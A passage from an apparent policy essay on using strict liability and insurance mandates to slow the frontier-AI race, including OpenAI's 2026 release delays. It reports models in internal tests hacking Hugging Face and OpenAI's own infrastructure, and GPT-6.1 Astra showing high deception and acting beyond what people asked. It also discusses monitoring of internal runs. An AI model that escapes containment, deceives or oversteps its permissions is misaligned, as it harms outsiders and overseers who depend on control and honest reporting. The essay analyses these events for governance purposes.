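Trout guesses that Altman and Musk would carry on much as before even if their companies had to hold $20 billion or $80 billion in cash against a major accident. This seems to imply that no charge would change their behaviour.

The best reply is that a cash requirement is a poor test of whether a charge would work, because holding the cash costs the company the same whether it tests a model for two days or two months. The company keeps the money unless there is an accident, and if tying up $80 billion costs 5 per cent a year, it loses $4 billion a year either way. A manager who cared only about money would have little reason to change the release date.

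The requirement also adds little to what a valuable company's owners already stand to lose. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, so an accident that ruined the company would cost its owners far more than $80 billion, with or without the requirement. Altman might carry on as before because he ignores financial risk or because he had already taken it into account, and we can't tell which from the thought experiment.

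Trout's answer is probably wrong for a smaller company. xAI was valued at $80 billion in March 2025, so the larger requirement would have required Musk to find cash equal to the company's entire value. Even $20 billion was more than five times OpenAI's revenue in 2024. Money that has to stay in a bank can't pay for computing power, so the requirement would have slowed both companies' growth whatever their leaders wanted, but it wouldn't have given them a reason to test more carefully.

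If releasing a model today cost OpenAI $1 billion more than releasing it in two months, Altman's choice would depend on his motive. He might well wait if he wanted this year's revenue, but he would pay if he believed the release would help decide who controls the most important technology in history. Trout's intuition is most persuasive for the second motive. He still recommends an insurance mandate, partly because insurers don't have to choose between safety research and winning customers.

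### Helping rivals and sharing research

Even where managers respond to financial incentives, courts can't make them pay for everything they do to speed up a race. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) describes several of these gaps, although Weil thinks liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance.

A developer that publishes details of its model can provoke the leading companies to hurry by raising v, their cost of waiting. If a leader's v goes from $80 million to $200 million a month, its delay falls from 3.7 months to 1.8 and the chance of the $100 billion accident rises from 0.16 to 0.4 per cent. This adds about $240 million in expected harm, and the developer that published the details pays none of it, because the chain of causes is too long for a lawsuit. Weil makes a similar point about misinformation and election interference, which can do widespread damage without giving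 anyone a good legal claim.

A company that publishes safety research helps its rivals and isn't paid for doing so. Better research raises k, the speed at which testing removes risk. In the base case, doubling k from 0.5 to 1 would let a fully liable developer release slightly sooner, after 1.6 months, with half as much risk remaining. Its total expected cost would fall by $245 million, from about $767 million to $522 million. If five developers could each use the same method for one release, together they would save more than $1.2 billion, but no single developer would spend $500 million to invent it.

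This gap could be large because much of the necessary research is still basic. Trout noted in 2025 that research on controlling useful but untrustworthy AI systems was less than a year old, and that many experts thought small improvements to existing training methods would not be enough. Weil suggests supporting this research through prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy. A single insurer for all the frontier developers could also pay for some of it.

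### Developers abroad

A foreign developer is liable if its model injures someone in a country with strict liability, but Weil warns that victims may struggle to collect if the developer has few assets there. Suppose a Chinese company with $1 billion of property in the United States causes the $100 billion accident. Unless Chinese courts enforced the American judgment, s would be 0.01. The company would behave almost as if the law didn't exist, and its American rivals would have to assume that it wouldn't slow down if they did.

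A strict law could also encourage developers to move to whichever country has the most convenient rules, which Weil calls regulatory arbitrage. He doesn't estimate how many would leave. The danger is probably greater for new companies than for frontier developers like OpenAI or Anthropic, which would have to move staff and computing power and would still want to sell to American customers.

Weil proposes a treaty in which each country agrees to enforce liability judgments from the other's courts. An insurance mandate could achieve part of this without a treaty, by requiring any company that sells access to a frontier model in the United States to buy cover from an insurer there. Victims could then collect from the insurer. The mandate wouldn't work for a company that publishes its model's weights abroad and sells nothing to Americans, because it would have no American sales to lose.

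### Governments and their contractors

Many governments can't be sued unless they consent. The US government consents to some lawsuits under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but mainly for negligence. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about damage from the sonic booms of military aircraft, the Supreme Court held that the Act doesn't allow strict liability claims. The Act also excludes claims over policy judgments, which might include a decision to deploy an AI system early because of a military threat. If the government took over a frontier developer, strict liability would probably stop applying to the most important decisions.

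Changing the law to allow these claims might not help much. Weil argues that officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones, since taxpayers pay the damages. He suggests other controls on government use, such as AI systems designed to obey the law even when an official tells them not to.

A private company that works for the government may be able to share some of this protection. The leading case is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which began when a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and a pilot drowned because he couldn't open the escape hatch. The Supreme Court said that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

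1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment met them.
3. The contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

An ordinary model that a developer sells to both businesses and the Pentagon would probably fail the first condition, because the developer designed it. A version with safeguards removed to meet a detailed military order would be more likely to meet that condition. The third condition encourages a developer to share bad test results but not to look for them, since a company that skips a test has no known danger to report. A developer racing for a defence contract could therefore face a weaker liability charge than one racing for ordinary customers. A statute on AI liability could say whether the defence applies, and an insurance mandate could require cover for government work.

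### Racing inside the company

A developer can delay a public release for months while rushing to use the same model internally to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. In that case, the date that matters for safety is the first day the model can access anything it could damage.

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. According to Fortune (2026), they hacked four services besides Hugging Face.

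Liability can apply to breaches like these because they harm outsiders immediately. It is less effective when the harm comes late. Suppose a developer hurriedly uses a model to write the training software for its successor, and the model introduces a flaw that causes an accident two years later. Nobody outside the company can sue until then, because nobody has been injured. Strict liability would spare the victims from proving that the earlier decision was careless, but the managers who made it may have left, and the accident may be too large for the company to pay for.

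Meanwhile, developers have to pay for precautions immediately. OpenAI now monitors its riskiest internal work with automated systems that look for unauthorised access and other suspicious behaviour. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work itself. Before the breach, it had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools in this way. An insurer covering internal use could charge lower premiums to developers with better monitoring, which would give them a reason to pay for it before anyone was hurt.

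### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI delayed several projects in the summer and autumn of 2026 without a strict liability law. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and put its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company said its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Altman told Fortune that the escape was OpenAI's biggest wake-up call.

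Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI would slow the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations less than four weeks later, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The slowdown gave OpenAI time for extra safety testing, but the delay may have been short.

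OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and gave up an October launch altogether. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. Ray reports that it was also willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. Jain said the company wanted models to be safe during internal development as well as after release.

Several things made this decision easier. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). Customers already had something new, so v was probably much lower than for a company with an old model and a stronger rival. OpenAI also had a replacement soon, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). Paying customers would also notice deception, which gives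 a developer a commercial reason to fix it.

OpenAI was also under political pressure. According to TechSpot, it announced its August slowdown little more than a week after Senator Bernie Sanders warned AI companies that the Senate might act if they did not slow down. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the GPT-6.1 announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The timing suggests politics may have mattered, but we can't tell how much, because the company was also responding to accidents and bad test results.

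These delays are evidence against the view that competition always makes a developer release as soon as it can. They are weak evidence about how well liability works. OpenAI publicly cited the model's behaviour, not damages, as its reason for shelving the model, but ordinary negligence law already applied and the company may have considered it privately. In the formula, a ruined reputation or a hostile Congress has the same effect as damages, since each makes an accident worse for the developer. If OpenAI responded to those threats, it would probably respond to a large enough charge too, at least when a replacement model was only weeks away.

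One company's voluntary pause also doesn't reliably lead others to pause. In August, while OpenAI was pausing some of its training, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That may have been true, since the breach happened at OpenAI. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called OpenAI's announcement "the case for safety by press release" and questioned whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight, tbreak reports.

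OpenAI has asked for "government interventions that shift incentives" to help slow frontier AI development, and a liability charge would fit that description. But a company can support such interventions in general and resist particular rules. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI responded that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require.

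Political and public pressure also depends on outsiders learning about a danger. OpenAI did not confirm that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra until The Wall Street Journal reported the decision. A less careful developer could have kept the same test results secret and released the model. It would have avoided criticism for a while, but under strict liability its managers would still have had to consider what the company would owe if the model hurt someone.
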